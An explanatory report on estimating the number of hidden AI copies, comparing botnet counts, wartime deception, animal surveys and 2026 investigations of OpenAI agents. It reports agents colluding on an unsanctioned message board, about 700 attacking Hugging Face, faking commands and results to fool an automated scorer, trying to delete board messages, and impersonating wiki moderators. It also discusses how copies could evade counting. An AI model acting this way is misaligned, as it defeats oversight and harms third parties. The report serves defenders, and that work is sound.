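Counting addresses would make a thousand copies look like 10,000 if each used ten addresses of its own, or like 50 if every twenty shared one address behind a router. If the number of addresses per copy happened to equal the number of copies per address, the count would be right, but only by accident. Counting the names that AI agents choose for themselves would have the same problem.

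John Douceur of Microsoft Research analysed deliberate overcounting in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Douceur considered a checker who has no trusted authority to vouch for identities and can only test each one by giving it computing work. If the checker tests everyone at the same moment, a party with the computing power of 50 basic machines can pass as 50 individuals. If the tests come one after another, a single machine can take them all under different names and present any number of identities. Accepting identities because other members vouch for them also fails once enough members lie.

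Defenders could use this result to limit an overcount. If 1,000 identities complete work at the same time, and each task requires a whole running copy, they must have about 1,000 copies' worth of computing power between them. The test doesn't limit an undercount, because a copy can stay hidden by not taking it.

### Counting in a network whose members may lie

Defenders might try to map the population by asking each known copy which others it communicates with. Suppose one copy, A, claims 500 contacts and relays messages to and from them. If A is the only route to those contacts, it could have written all 500 sets of replies itself. It could also claim to have no contacts when it has 500. Because a lone copy can send the same messages as one with 500 contacts, questioning copies through A can't determine N.

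In computer science, a Byzantine member of a network is one that may behave in any way. Counting is impossible if Byzantine members can stand between the counter and an unknown part of the network, for the reason just given. At least a rough count becomes possible when honest members form a large majority and have so many links with one another that the Byzantine members can't cut off any substantial part of the network. The honest members can then check claims by other routes.

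A rogue population might contain no honest members from the defenders' point of view, apart from any the defenders had planted. The favourable results would then not apply, and defenders would need something from outside the conversation, such as evidence of the computers the copies were using.

### Ever infected or currently running

Botnets are the closest case with a large body of real measurements. Security researchers have published counts of them since at least 2004, and figures for the same botnet often differ by a factor of ten.

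Some of those gaps are differences in definition. In 2007, Rajab and colleagues distinguished a botnet's footprint, all the machines infected at any point in its life, from its live population, the bots connected at the same moment. N, as defined for AI copies, corresponds to the live population. The researchers tracked botnets by joining the chat channels that operators used to send commands. About half the botnets announced their members there. Among these, the footprints were more than 450,000 by user identifier and around 100,000 by address, while live populations were normally a few thousand. One botnet had 48,500 members over the whole tracking period but no more than 3,000 at once, a ratio of 16. Live populations were smaller than footprints because bots turned over rapidly and the operators' servers had limited capacity.

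Operators also made counting harder by telling bots to open extra connections and join other channels. In 20 botnets with a combined footprint of about 130,000, Rajab and colleagues counted 2,383,500 of these clones, or about 18 for every bot. The duplication was deliberate, but nothing in the logs they describe suggests that it was meant to mislead anyone counting. The closest thing to concealment was that the other 48% of the botnets did not publish their membership, which left the researchers with no direct count, but not a false one.

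### False entries in the Storm botnet

Storm was a botnet whose members found one another through shared contact lists instead of a central server. A researcher could count them by crawling, which meant asking one bot for its contacts, asking those contacts for theirs, and continuing until no new names appeared. Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues showed in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem* (2008) that this method could badly overcount. On a typical day, a crawler would collect over 900,000 identifiers and over 300,000 addresses, but the researchers put the number of active bots at under 40,000. The identifier count was therefore at least 22 times too high, and the address count at least 7 times too high.

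Much of the excess was stale or false entries. Storm's software couldn't delete dead contacts, so machines that had left stayed on other bots' lists. At one representative moment in February 2008, the crawler's records held 290,262 entries. Only 13% were behaving like active bots, and the crawler had discarded 75% within the previous two hours.

Outsiders also put false entries into the network, some of them to disrupt it. One party in Germany was flooding Storm with thousands of fake addresses. On 10 March, about 5,000 supposed bots appeared at once and then stopped answering messages. The researchers' own crawler picked a new random identifier for every message, so anyone counting identifiers would eventually have counted it as millions of bots. This amounts to a Sybil attack on the count by people studying or fighting the botnet, not by its operator.

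A programming error in Storm let Kanich and colleagues check their work. Storm was meant to choose identifiers from an enormous range, but a flaw in its random-number generator limited it to 32,767 possible values, so any entry with an identifier outside that set was an impostor. When the researchers applied this test to the entries they had already classed as active, the total barely changed, which is good evidence that their other filters worked. The test relied on impostors not knowing about the flaw. The flaw also meant that identifiers could not be used to count real bots, since different machines inevitably shared them. Counting every identifier gave far too many bots, and counting only the valid ones could never give more than 32,767.

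The number of bots counted depended heavily on the filter. Storm originally shared its network with ordinary file-sharing users. In one day's data from that network, the identifier test showed that 35% of the machines were Storm bots. A filter based on how machines labelled their files classed 94% as bots, and one based on what they searched for found only one bot.

Crawlers can also undercount. Home routers and firewalls often block unsolicited messages, so a crawler that makes the first contact can't reach the machines behind them. Researchers can instead run a sensor, a machine that waits for bots to contact it. In January 2008, Kanich and colleagues made their crawler work partly like a sensor by having it answer incoming messages and take positions in the network that bots were likely to contact. The number of active bots it recorded rose from 22,833 the day before the change to 37,472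 the day after. Growth in the botnet may explain a little of that 64% increase, but most of it probably came from existing bots behind routers and firewalls.

Other people's figures for Storm ranged still more widely. *RatBot* (Yan, Chen and Eidenbenz, 2010) lists an estimate of 50 million machines and a count of over 500,000 addresses alongside the figure of under 40,000. The largest is more than 1,000 times the smallest. Storm changed over the years, so measurement error explains only part of the gap, and nobody has a true total that would show how much.

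### Changing addresses: Torpig, Hajime and Mirai

Researchers got a much more accurate count of the Torpig botnet. According to The Register (2009), they registered one of the domain names its bots were programmed to contact, and for ten days the infected machines reported to them instead of to the criminals. Each bot sent an identifier, normally derived from the computer's hard disk, so the researchers could recognise a machine when its IP address changed. They counted more than 180,000 machines, which had connected from 1.2 million IP addresses, so counting addresses would have given nearly seven times the number of machines.

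Internet providers caused this error by periodically giving customers new addresses, and it grows with the length of the count. Böck, Levin and colleagues note in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (2023) that counting addresses over a single day overstated Torpig's size by only 36.5%. A shorter count avoids most of the duplication but misses machines that are switched off at the time. Many researchers have dealt with this by reporting the largest number of addresses active at once.

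Böck and colleagues proposed a correction called CARDCount. If a provider changes addresses every d days and the count lasts T days, then

estimated machines = addresses × d / (d + T).

If addresses change daily and the count lasts a week, the fraction is 1/8, so 800 addresses would indicate 100 machines. A machine shows eight addresses instead of seven because the week usually starts and ends partway through the time it holds an address. Real providers leave some addresses assigned longer than others, so CARDCount averages this fraction over the durations observed at each provider.

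The researchers tested the method on RIPE Atlas, a set of measurement devices that volunteers host around the world, because they knew exactly how many devices it had. Over 28 days, counting addresses gave 5.12 times the true number, CARDCount gave 0.91 times, and the best simultaneous count gave 0.97 times. Atlas devices rarely go offline, which suits a simultaneous count. When the researchers simulated seeing each device in only 30% of hours, the simultaneous count fell to about half the true number, while CARDCount still gave 0.89 times. In some of these simulations, the true number lay outside CARDCount's confidence interval, because the interval allowed for variation in address durations but not for devices coming and going.

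They then applied all three methods to Hajime and Mirai, two botnets made up of devices such as routers and cameras. The one-day and seven-day figures are averages:

| Botnet and length of count | Distinct addresses | CARDCount | Best simultaneous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hajime, 1 day | 4,592 | 4,108 | 3,096 |
| Hajime, 7 days | 11,290 | 5,930 | 3,351 |
| Hajime, 28 days | 33,496 | 7,269 | 3,521 |
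| Mirai, 1 day | 3,387 | 2,980 | 1,837 |
| Mirai, 7 days | 11,396 | 5,769 | 2,187 |
| Mirai, 28 days | 37,389 | 8,654 | 2,673 |

Over 28 days, the highest count is 9.5 times the lowest for Hajime and 14 times for Mirai. Changing addresses and rapid turnover cause these gaps, with no sign of concealment. The counts cover only part of each botnet, because the researchers had enough information about address changes for only 1.5% of Hajime's addresses and 3.9% of Mirai's.

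Böck and colleagues describe CARDCount as 51.6% more accurate than the previous best method for Hajime and 69.1% more accurate for Mirai. But nobody knew the true number of bots in either botnet, so these percentages only measure how far the simultaneous count falls below CARDCount's own estimate. The Atlas tests are a good reason to prefer CARDCount, but they don't show how close its estimates were to the true size of a real botnet. CARDCount also treats seven bots that each last one day as a single bot over a week, so it will tend to underestimate the total number of infected machines.

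Shared addresses lower the count further. In the full Hajime data, 9.5% of addresses had at least two bots behind them at the same time. The researchers could see this only because Hajime bots generate identifiers, and they know of no general way to count bots behind a shared address without them.

### Incentives to publish a large number

A 2011 report on botnet counts by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, added a human cause of error to the technical ones. It said that because big numbers attract attention, there is "a significant incentive for overestimation", according to eWeek. It also linked the size of a reported threat to the chance of getting funding. Published estimates at the time included 7 to 9 million machines for the Conficker botnet, over 13 million for Mariposa and 30 million for Bredolab, often without any explanation of the method.

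ENISA's argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much any of those three figures was inflated. Torpig's address total, which could be compared with a good count, was nearly seven times too high for purely technical reasons. An incentive could still affect which of two available numbers a company announces. Operators could also often use far fewer machines in an attack than they had infected, according to ENISA findings reported in Virus Bulletin's *ENISA calls for revised botnet measurements* (2011).

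Rival companies could get different counts for the same botnet at about the same time. Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements* describes counts of Flashback, a botnet of Apple Macs, that ranged from just over 500,000 to 1 million on a single day. One company later reported that infections had fallen to tens of thousands, while another still found 700,000.

Attempts by botnets to falsify their size are much less well documented. The clearest figure comes from Yan and colleagues, who simulated a hypothetical botnet built to resist counting and found that a simple count of addresses could be about ten times too high. That is about twice the apparent excess for Hajime and Mirai, where 28-day address counts were between four and five times CARDCount's estimates. Changing addresses and deliberate falsification could both distort the same count, and correcting for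 changing addresses wouldn't remove the error from falsification.

### Where AI copies would differ from bots

The botnet errors came mostly from targets that weren't trying to distort the count. CARDCount can correct for changing addresses because internet providers decide when most of those changes happen, and they don't do it to mislead researchers. AI copies that could choose where to run and when to move would have some control over both the number of identities per copy (k) and the number of copies per identity (s). A correction based on past behaviour would then fail whenever the copies changed their behaviour. The error for AI copies could therefore be larger than the overcounts found for botnets, such as nearly 7 times for Torpig and at least 22 times for Storm.

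Analysts can also learn more from a captured bot than they probably could from a captured AI copy. Bots in one botnet run the same fixed program, so taking one apart can show how all of them generate identifiers and how often they call in. That is how Kanich and colleagues found the flaw in Storm. Two AI copies with identical weights could send very different amounts of traffic because they were working on different tasks, even if neither was trying to hide. Searchers would need to observe many copies in many situations to get a reliable average for traffic per copy.

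AI copies also don't correspond to machines the way bots do. A bot is a small program, and one infected computer normally counts as one bot. An AI copy may be spread over many machines, as Anthropic's was over 15 TV boxes, or it may share a large server and its address with several other copies. A count of addresses could therefore be far above or far below N.

AI copies should be easier to count than botnet members in one respect. Each copy needs substantial memory and computing power, so pretending to be 1,000 working copies at once would take about as much hardware as running them. A botnet can fake members with much less hardware. Douceur's simultaneous test is therefore more useful for detecting exaggerated numbers of AI copies, though not for detecting hidden ones.

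Researchers had a nearly complete list of Torpig's bots because every bot had to report to its operator's server, and the researchers took over that server's role. A population of AI copies might have no operator and no central server to take over. Botnet operators also had to keep their machines active to make money, for example by sending spam or stealing passwords, and researchers could measure that activity. Copies that mainly tried to survive might produce much less of it, although they would still use electricity and computing power that somebody else was paying for.

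## How wrong were counts of armies and animals that avoided being counted?

Governments have sometimes tried to mislead the people counting their weapons, which botnet operators rarely did to the people counting their machines. In a few cases, later evidence shows roughly how large the error was. Wary animals and elusive fish are a useful comparison because they can distort a count without intending to.

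### Ten bombers counted as forty

In July 1955, the Soviet Union showed its new long-range jet bomber, the M-4 Bison, at an air display. Apparently the same 10 aircraft flew around the reviewing stand in different formations, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of American estimates of Soviet forces. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since some of an air force's planes are always out of service, analysts assumed the 20 could be as little as half the total, which meant there could be 40. The 10 planes were probably all the Bisons in existence, so double counting and the correction for unseen planes had each doubled the number, making the highest estimate four times too high.

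Accounts of the display differ. *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* (Mihalka, 1982) reports that 29 planes flew past in three flights, when about ten were operational. Arms Control Wonk (2012) reports that the same ten bombers, a mixture of Bisons and another type, passed six times. By these accounts, the display alone would have multiplied the count by about three or six instead of two.

Analysts then inferred a production rate from the display, and this inference did more damage than the count itself. The US Air Force came to believe there were almost 100 Bisons. In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons. American estimates of heavy-bomber production nevertheless stayed well above the true figure until the end of 1957. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in total.

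The display only partly explains this. American analysts already expected the Soviet Union to build a large bomber force, as the United States had. In an official estimate of March 1956, which the CIA history reprints, they admitted that their evidence was incomplete and that they relied partly on their own judgement of what Soviet leaders would want. They expected the leaders to put substantial effort into long-range bombers, but the leaders chose missiles instead, a possibility the analysts had mentioned. Soviet officials didn't have to make false claims about their bombers, and Mihalka notes that they said little about the size of the force. The analysts extrapolated from a few misleading data points that the officials had supplied.

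A deceiver can also change the direction of the error. In the mid-1930s, Germany exaggerated its military strength to deter other countries from intervening against it. The inflated figures then appeared in the British press and added to the pressure on Britain to rearm. According to Mihalka, Germany responded by falsely suggesting that its rearmament would only keep pace with Britain's. An analyst who had learned to discount German figures would then have made the wrong correction.

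### Decoys and missing wrecks in Kosovo

In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to make it withdraw its forces from Kosovo. The forces hid their vehicles under trees and between buildings and put out decoys. The Los Angeles Times (1999) described fake wooden tanks draped with plastic sheeting, and a NATO pilot recalled in an article from NDU Press (2019) that decoys multiplied as the war went on. An air force that mistakes decoys for tanks will count too many tanks destroyed and therefore too few remaining.

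Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) compares four tallies of Yugoslav losses:

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Newsweek took its figures from a working draft by a NATO team that had searched Kosovo on the ground. Press coverage such as *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed* (Dejevsky, 2000) compared 58 accurate strikes with 744 that NATO had "confirmed", a ratio of nearly 13.

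Part of this gap comes from counting different things. According to a British government answer in Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament, NATO's 93 were vehicles successfully struck, including those only damaged. The search team had found 26 destroyed vehicles in that category, 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. Newsweek's figure of 14 matches the tanks alone. Comparing 93 with 26 gives a ratio of 3.6, about half the ratio from the table's figures. For armoured personnel carriers, however, NATO claimed 153 successful strikes and had physical evidence of only 12 destroyed.

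NATO's investigators had started from 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. According to the Independent, they found 26 wrecks on site, validated 67 strikes through several sources, and classed 19 reports as duplicates, 60 as unconfirmed and 9 as strikes on decoys. The dispute is mostly about the 67. NATO said the Yugoslav army had removed damaged vehicles for repair or spare parts. Air & Space Forces Magazine supports this by noting that the army had about a hundred heavy transporters and at least ten days to withdraw before the search team arrived. The article's writer had been a consultant to the US Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, so she had an interest in the outcome, but the explanation is reasonable.

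There is also evidence against it. The search team found none of the drag marks that towing wrecks would leave. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations listed only nine fewer tanks at the start of 2000 than a year earlier, although Yugoslavia supplied those numbers itself. A letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine also disputed the analysis. According to the letter, US Air Forces in Europe had considered 124 of the 181 claims plausible and another analysis centre 110, but NATO's team could make a case for only 77 and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 multiple hits as separate ones.

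Nobody has established the true number. If the army removed 67 damaged vehicles, NATO's September count was about right. If it removed none and the other strikes missed or hit decoys, the count was 3.6 times the true number. Under the same two assumptions, the Pentagon's June figure of 120 was 1.3 times and 4.6 times the true number, respectively.

Decoys might explain little of this error. Investigators identified only 9 decoys among the 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, and 25 across all types of target. But these are only the decoys they recognised. They validated a strike if one other source supported the pilot's report, and that source could be the pilot's own cockpit video. The two sources were not independent in the mark–recapture sense, because a decoy good enough to fool the pilot might also fool someone watching the video.

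The error had a smaller effect on the estimate of surviving vehicles. NATO's commander estimated that Yugoslavia had 350 tanks in Kosovo. Subtracting 93 leaves 257, and subtracting 26 leaves 324, so a 3.6-fold error in the count of losses would make the estimate of remaining tanks only about a fifth too low. If there had been 100 tanks at the start, the same error would have made the estimate 7 instead of 74. A false count of removals therefore becomes much more dangerous as defenders near the end of a campaign.

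### Why serial numbers gave good counts of German tanks

Allied analysts got much better results with German tanks in the Second World War, because they found evidence that Germany wasn't manipulating. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, describe how analysts at the American embassy in London began in 1943 to collect serial numbers from captured equipment and documents. If a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the captured ones are a random sample, the highest number in the sample says a lot about the total. For n captured tanks with highest number M, Cheng and colleagues give the standard estimate as

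N̂ = M × (n + 1)/n − 1.

Four captured tanks with a highest serial number of 240 would give an estimate of 240 × 5/4 − 1 = 299 tanks. The formula adds to the highest number because the last tank built is unlikely to be among those captured.

German numbering was messier than this. Each type of tank had its own series, and factories often left the end of a block of 100 numbers unused when they changed models. The analysts noticed that too few of the serial numbers they had collected fell late in each block, and they corrected for it. Gearbox numbers were easier to use because they had no gaps, so one or two recently built tanks could be enough to update an estimate.

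After the war, Ruggles and Brodie compared the estimates with German production records:

| Month | Estimated tanks per month | Actual | Estimate / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 122 | 1.39 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 271 | 0.90 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 342 | 0.96 |

Other Allied intelligence had put German tank production in June 1940 at 1,000, about eight times the true figure. Ruggles and Brodie blame the overestimate on Nazi propaganda, which had used Germany's early victories to make it seem invincible.

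After 1940, manufacturers replaced their names on German tanks with three-letter codes as a security measure. The codes hid the factories' identities poorly, because many factories kept their distinctive nameplates and inspectors kept their old stamps. Ruggles and Brodie describe no attempt to falsify the serial numbers themselves, so for this count the tanks were a passive target. Germany needed consistent numbering to trace defects and supply the right spare parts, and falsifying it would have made both harder.

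The analysts still made large mistakes. They estimated that Germany had built 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944, when the true number was probably no more than 6,000, because they had counted components while a shortage of sheet metal was holding up final assembly. They underestimated production of assault guns by 71% in 1942 because the people collecting serial numbers in the field had neglected those guns. Their first estimate for the V-2 rocket was a minimum of 670, when 1,900 had been built, because many early rockets had a separate number series and were used up in tests instead of being fired at England or Belgium. The estimates for the last two periods were exactly right.

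### Wary rabbits and elusive fish

Animals can avoid traps without coordinating. Biologists can seldom measure the resulting error in their counts in the wild, but they can by trapping a population of known size. In an experiment that Edwards and Eberhardt published in 1967, trappers set live traps for 18 nights in an enclosure holding 135 cottontail rabbits. They caught 76 different rabbits: 43 once, 16 twice and 17 more often. An estimate from those figures that assumes every rabbit was equally likely to enter a trap on any night gives a population of about 97, which is 28% too low.

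Rabbits that became trap-shy after their first capture would have raised the estimate, for the same reason as with AI copies. The low result suggests that some rabbits' reluctance to enter a trap at all had a stronger effect. Chao's lower bound gives 131 for the same data, just under the true number. The bound works well here because the rabbits did not coordinate to control how often each was caught.

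Fish can cause a larger counting error even when they aren't wary. Managers often judge the size of a stock from the catch rate, such as tonnes caught per day of fishing. If the surviving fish gather in a few places and boats go straight there, catches can stay high while the stock collapses. Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability. In 2001, Harley, Myers and Dunn compared commercial catch rates with independent research surveys in 297 data series. They modelled the catch rate as proportional to abundance raised to a power, where a power below 1 means that catch rates fall more slowly than the stock. For cod, flatfish and related groups, the average power was between 0.64 and 0.75.

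At a power of 0.7, a stock that has lost 90% of its fish still yields 20% of the original catch rate, so a manager who assumes a power of 1 will think twice as many fish remain as really do. The error grows as the stock shrinks, and after a 99% loss the manager will think there are four times as many fish as there really are. Searchers looking for AI copies could cause a similar error by returning to the kinds of machine where they had found copies before.

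### Terror plots that nobody has found

People planning a terrorist attack are closer to rogue copies in that they have strong reasons to hide and may cooperate. In *Terror Queues*, published in 2010, Edward Kaplan of Yale University proposed a way to estimate the number of undetected plots. He treats plots as customers and undercover agents as servers. An agent is either free to look for new plots or busy with one already detected, and the number of busy agents helps estimate how many plots remain undetected. Cheng and colleagues group this kind of method with others that use the timing of events in a queue.

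For example, suppose 20 of 100 agents are busy and each detected plot occupies one agent for 100 days. To keep 20 agents busy, the service must be detecting a new plot every five days. Suppose also that one free agent would need 10,000 days on average to find any particular plot, so the 80 free agents together would need 125 days. If each plot takes 125 days to find and the agents find one every five days, there must be about 125 / 5 = 25 undetected plots.

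The basic model assumes that a plot's chance of detection depends on how many agents are free, and that plotters don't adapt to the search. If plotters learned from arrests and became half as easy to find, fewer agents would be busy, and the estimate would settle at about 12 plots while 25 remained. The agency could easily mistake this drop for success when the search was actually becoming less effective.

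Kaplan did consider one kind of deception when he extended the model to let agents detect fake plots, partly because terrorists deliberately spread false information. This helps if the agency knows how often its detections are false, but plotters could change that rate too. Nobody has a complete list of the plots in progress at a given time, so the size of the errors in the estimates is unknown.

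### Did coordination make the errors larger?

These cases don't show that deception made counts more wrong than other sources of error did. The Soviet display produced a fourfold overestimate. NATO's count of Yugoslav armour was off by anywhere from nothing to a factor of 3.6, and concealment contributed to whatever error there was. Analysts overestimated V-1 production threefold without being deceived, and counts of the Storm botnet's identifiers were at least 22 times too high, mainly because of stale and false entries that its operator hadn't planted. The comparison is rough because the cases involve different methods and quantities. The Soviet and Yugoslav governments were also hiding large machines that needed bases, fuel and crews, which limited how much they could deceive observers.

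Coordination seems to matter more for whether anyone notices the error. The wartime estimate of V-1 production conflicted with the number of bombs being launched. The low estimate of assault guns conflicted with a separate estimate of the guns fitted to them, which turned out to be correct. Nobody was manipulating the different sources to make them agree, so analysts had evidence of both mistakes at the time, although they didn't resolve them.

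A coordinated deceiver can try to make separate sources agree on false information. In 1963, the Czechoslovak general staff set out to mislead NATO about the strength of its army. Mihalka quotes an account by Ladislav Bittman, a former head of the country's disinformation department. The staff gave distorted information to the press, supplied matching material to hundreds of double agents, built dummy missile ramps and staged a false transfer of army units. An analyst who compared newspapers, agents' reports and photographs could have found that all three agreed.

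### Deceptions that nobody exposed

Bittman's department never learned whether the operation had worked. NATO's command didn't react, and the only sign of success was that the Russians insisted on continuing it. We can't calculate a ratio to compare with other cases, because there is no record of what NATO analysts believed as a result.

All the historical evidence has a selection problem, because an error can be measured only if someone later finds out both the true number and what the counters had estimated. The Allies got German production records because Germany lost the war. American analysts got photographs of Soviet bases. In Kosovo, investigators arrived a few weeks after the army had left, and the count is still in dispute. If a government had hidden half its tanks and nobody ever found out, historians would record the low count as accurate.

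The record is probably biased towards deceptions that made a force look larger. Bombers that don't exist are eventually exposed because they never appear at any base, whereas a hidden reserve that is never used may leave no evidence. The record may also omit many weak attempts that analysts ignored, so an average from the known cases could be too high or too low. The fourfold error of 1955 is best read as one example of what a government achieved with about ten aircraft, and it doesn't set an upper limit on the error for a population whose members could all take part in the deception.

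## What happened when investigators counted AI agents in 2026?

The AI agents that investigators counted in 2026 ran on infrastructure their developers controlled, and nobody has shown that they were hiding their numbers. They weren't strictly copies, because the developers' software launched them and they are not known to have started others. The developers could switch them off and had records of what many of them did. These agents should be far easier to count than a population in hiding, so problems that arose in counting them would probably arise with a hidden population too.

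### 1,200 agents on one message board

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but many found they could leave messages for one another on a server that supplied them with software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 of free computing credits on AI help, because there was far too much material to read without it.

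The investigators counted transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. This avoids most of the difficulty of telling agents apart, provided that the investigators have the right transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. To see how much of the activity these covered, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI model look for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the transcripts held only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger scale and put the share at roughly 30%.

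If the investigators had stopped there and divided 285 by 0.3, they would have estimated 950 agents, about a fifth fewer than the later count. At most 24% of the agents had produced 30% of the activity, so those OpenAI selected first were busier than average. Traffic counts have the same bias when searchers measure only the busiest copies.

OpenAI then ran a simpler search. The agents had adopted a convention of starting their messages with "zz", so OpenAI searched ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the board's location followed by those letters, and found 1,196 transcripts. The investigators took another 100 random messages and traced 93 of them to the exact action that had produced them. For another six or seven (the published breakdown adds up to 101), they found the likely agent but not the action. They couldn't trace the remaining one.

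Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. They traced 99 out of 100 messages to an agent, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 94.6% to nearly 100%, so "well over" is slightly generous, but the coverage was clearly good. The transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of the activity because some were cut short or lost material when an agent's computing environment reset.

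However, tracing a sample of messages is a weak test for agents that rarely post, because it measures the share of messages covered, which could be quite different from the share of agents. The board held about 63,000 messages apart from files, or more than 50 per agent. If another 500 agents had each written one message, they would have added less than 1% to the total, and a random sample of 100 messages would have had a 45% chance of including none of theirs. The investigators could then have traced every message in the sample and still missed 29% of the agents. There is no sign that this happened, and the search for "zz" should have caught such agents if their transcripts survived.

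The 1,200 is also a total over five days, like a botnet's footprint. When the attack on Hugging Face accelerated on 11 July, 533 agents were active on the board. Early the next morning, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time. The board stayed in use after the investigation period ended on 13 July, and a later group of agents rediscovered it. The board's lifetime total must therefore be higher than 1,200, but nobody has published one.

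The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on judgements about behaviour. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts and flagged agents that had attacked Hugging Face or clearly tried to help, such as by looking for login credentials. Wijk and colleagues warn that their AI analysts were often unreliable and that they could check only part of the work by hand. If the model had missed one attacker in ten and never flagged a bystander, the true number would be about 780. If it had caught every attacker but also flagged one bystander in five, the true number would be 575. Either error would be much smaller than the gaps between the botnet counts.

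### What a different marker would have hidden

The search for transcripts and the test of its coverage both relied on "zz", so the two lists were not independent. Suppose 1,500 agents had used the board and 300 of them had started their messages with other letters. The search would have returned 1,200 transcripts. The investigators would have sampled messages that started with "zz", traced nearly all of them to those transcripts, and concluded that they had about 99% of the agents when they had 80%.

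The part of the server that held the board contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million started with "zz". Wijk and colleagues examined the other 18.8 million with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that these entries didn't look like deliberate messages. The investigators would therefore probably have noticed if a large group of agents had used a different marker in the same place.

Agents that communicated elsewhere would have been harder to find. Some had started a different board about five hours before the main one, and the published examples of its messages don't begin with "zz". Others exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned messages on the server. Wijk and colleagues thought this estimate fitted what they had seen, but they didn't investigate it carefully. They also searched the transcripts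 for other channels and concluded that these carried a small minority of the communication. But most of their transcripts came from the search for "zz", so they would rarely have included an agent that used only another channel.

Comparing the two sets of transcripts gives a rough idea of how much the count depends on the search. Together they came to about 1,300 transcripts, so around 100 of the original 285 can't have been among the 1,196 found by searching for "zz". OpenAI had selected those 100 for signs of intrusion. They may have fallen outside the "zz" search's dates, or the agents may never have used the main board. It would be a mistake to treat the two sets as mark–recapture lists, because one search looked for intruders and the other for users of a message board. With about 181 transcripts in common, that method would give an estimate of 285 × 1,196 / 181, or about 1,900 agents.

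The agents had good reason to keep using the same marker, because they cooperated closely and it made their messages easy for other agents to find. Some even accepted failure on their own tests to help the group. Nothing in the investigation suggests that they expected anyone to count them by the marker.

The agents falsified some records to fool an automated scorer. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained faked commands or results. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, although they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Their first search for deception missed the fakes. They came across some in follow-up work, then searched specifically for tampering and found the 96. Agents also tried to edit or delete messages on the board, apparently without success. A transcript with a few faked results still counts as one transcript, so the fakes hardly affect the figure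 of 1,200. They could affect the figure of 700, which depends on the transcripts accurately recording what each agent did.

### 3,700 names on a German wiki

collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published on 4 September, described about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on public websites. Most were on DSE wiki, an old German-language site that people had almost stopped using. The agents had been sharing answers to timed research questions. They called themselves OpenAI agents, and 98.5% of their edits on DSE wiki came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses. Von Arx and her colleagues believe these agents were a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face. As outsiders, the researchers had no transcripts, so they could count only what the agents had posted.

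According to collusion.wiki, the agents used more than 3,700 different names. The Spanish news agency EFE reported 3,103 agents, responsible for 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages between 11 May and 2 July. Neither source explains the difference. Both totals average nearly five posts per name, so the smaller one probably covers less of the data. Moltchat Agent Commons' *Explore like your agent did*, a guide to a searchable archive of the posts, also gives 3,103 but calls them "handles", which is more accurate because nobody knows how many agents used them.

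The agents made up their own names, usually from a word about the task and a date, as in "OAIResearchMar26". Each agent had apparently been given a random date as the current date. Many agents received the same questions, so they could easily choose the same names. If 20 agents combined the same word with a random day of the year, there would be a 41% chance that at least two had the same name. Any number of agents could have shared a name without a date, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

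One agent could also have posted under several names, and some agents impersonated the site's moderators. The 3,700 names would mean 1,850 agents if each agent used two names and shared neither, or 7,400 if each agent used one name and shared it with one other agent. Neither total includes agents that read the wiki without posting. Some short posts are also missing, because DSE wiki did not guarantee to keep edits of 64 characters or fewer and its moderators deleted many of the agents' pages.

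Names also caused trouble on the Hugging Face agents' board, even for investigators who had transcripts. Wijk and colleagues at first thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was part of the names of two agents with the same task. One agent on that board accidentally posted as another, and at least 19 agents began publishing cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. The investigators could resolve such confusion by finding the transcript in which an agent had written the message, an option that von Arx and her colleagues did not have.

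Far fewer than 3,700 agents would have been running at the same time. The agents made about 13,000 of their edits in the seven days from 16 June. If 2,600 different agents made those edits and each ran for two hours, an average of about 31 (2,600 × 2 hours / 168 hours) would have been running at once. The two-hour figure is a guess, but the agents' questions came with time limits of minutes, so many short-lived agents are more plausible than thousands running together for weeks. For defenders who need N, a total of names collected over six weeks could be about a hundred times too high.

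### How many other sites?

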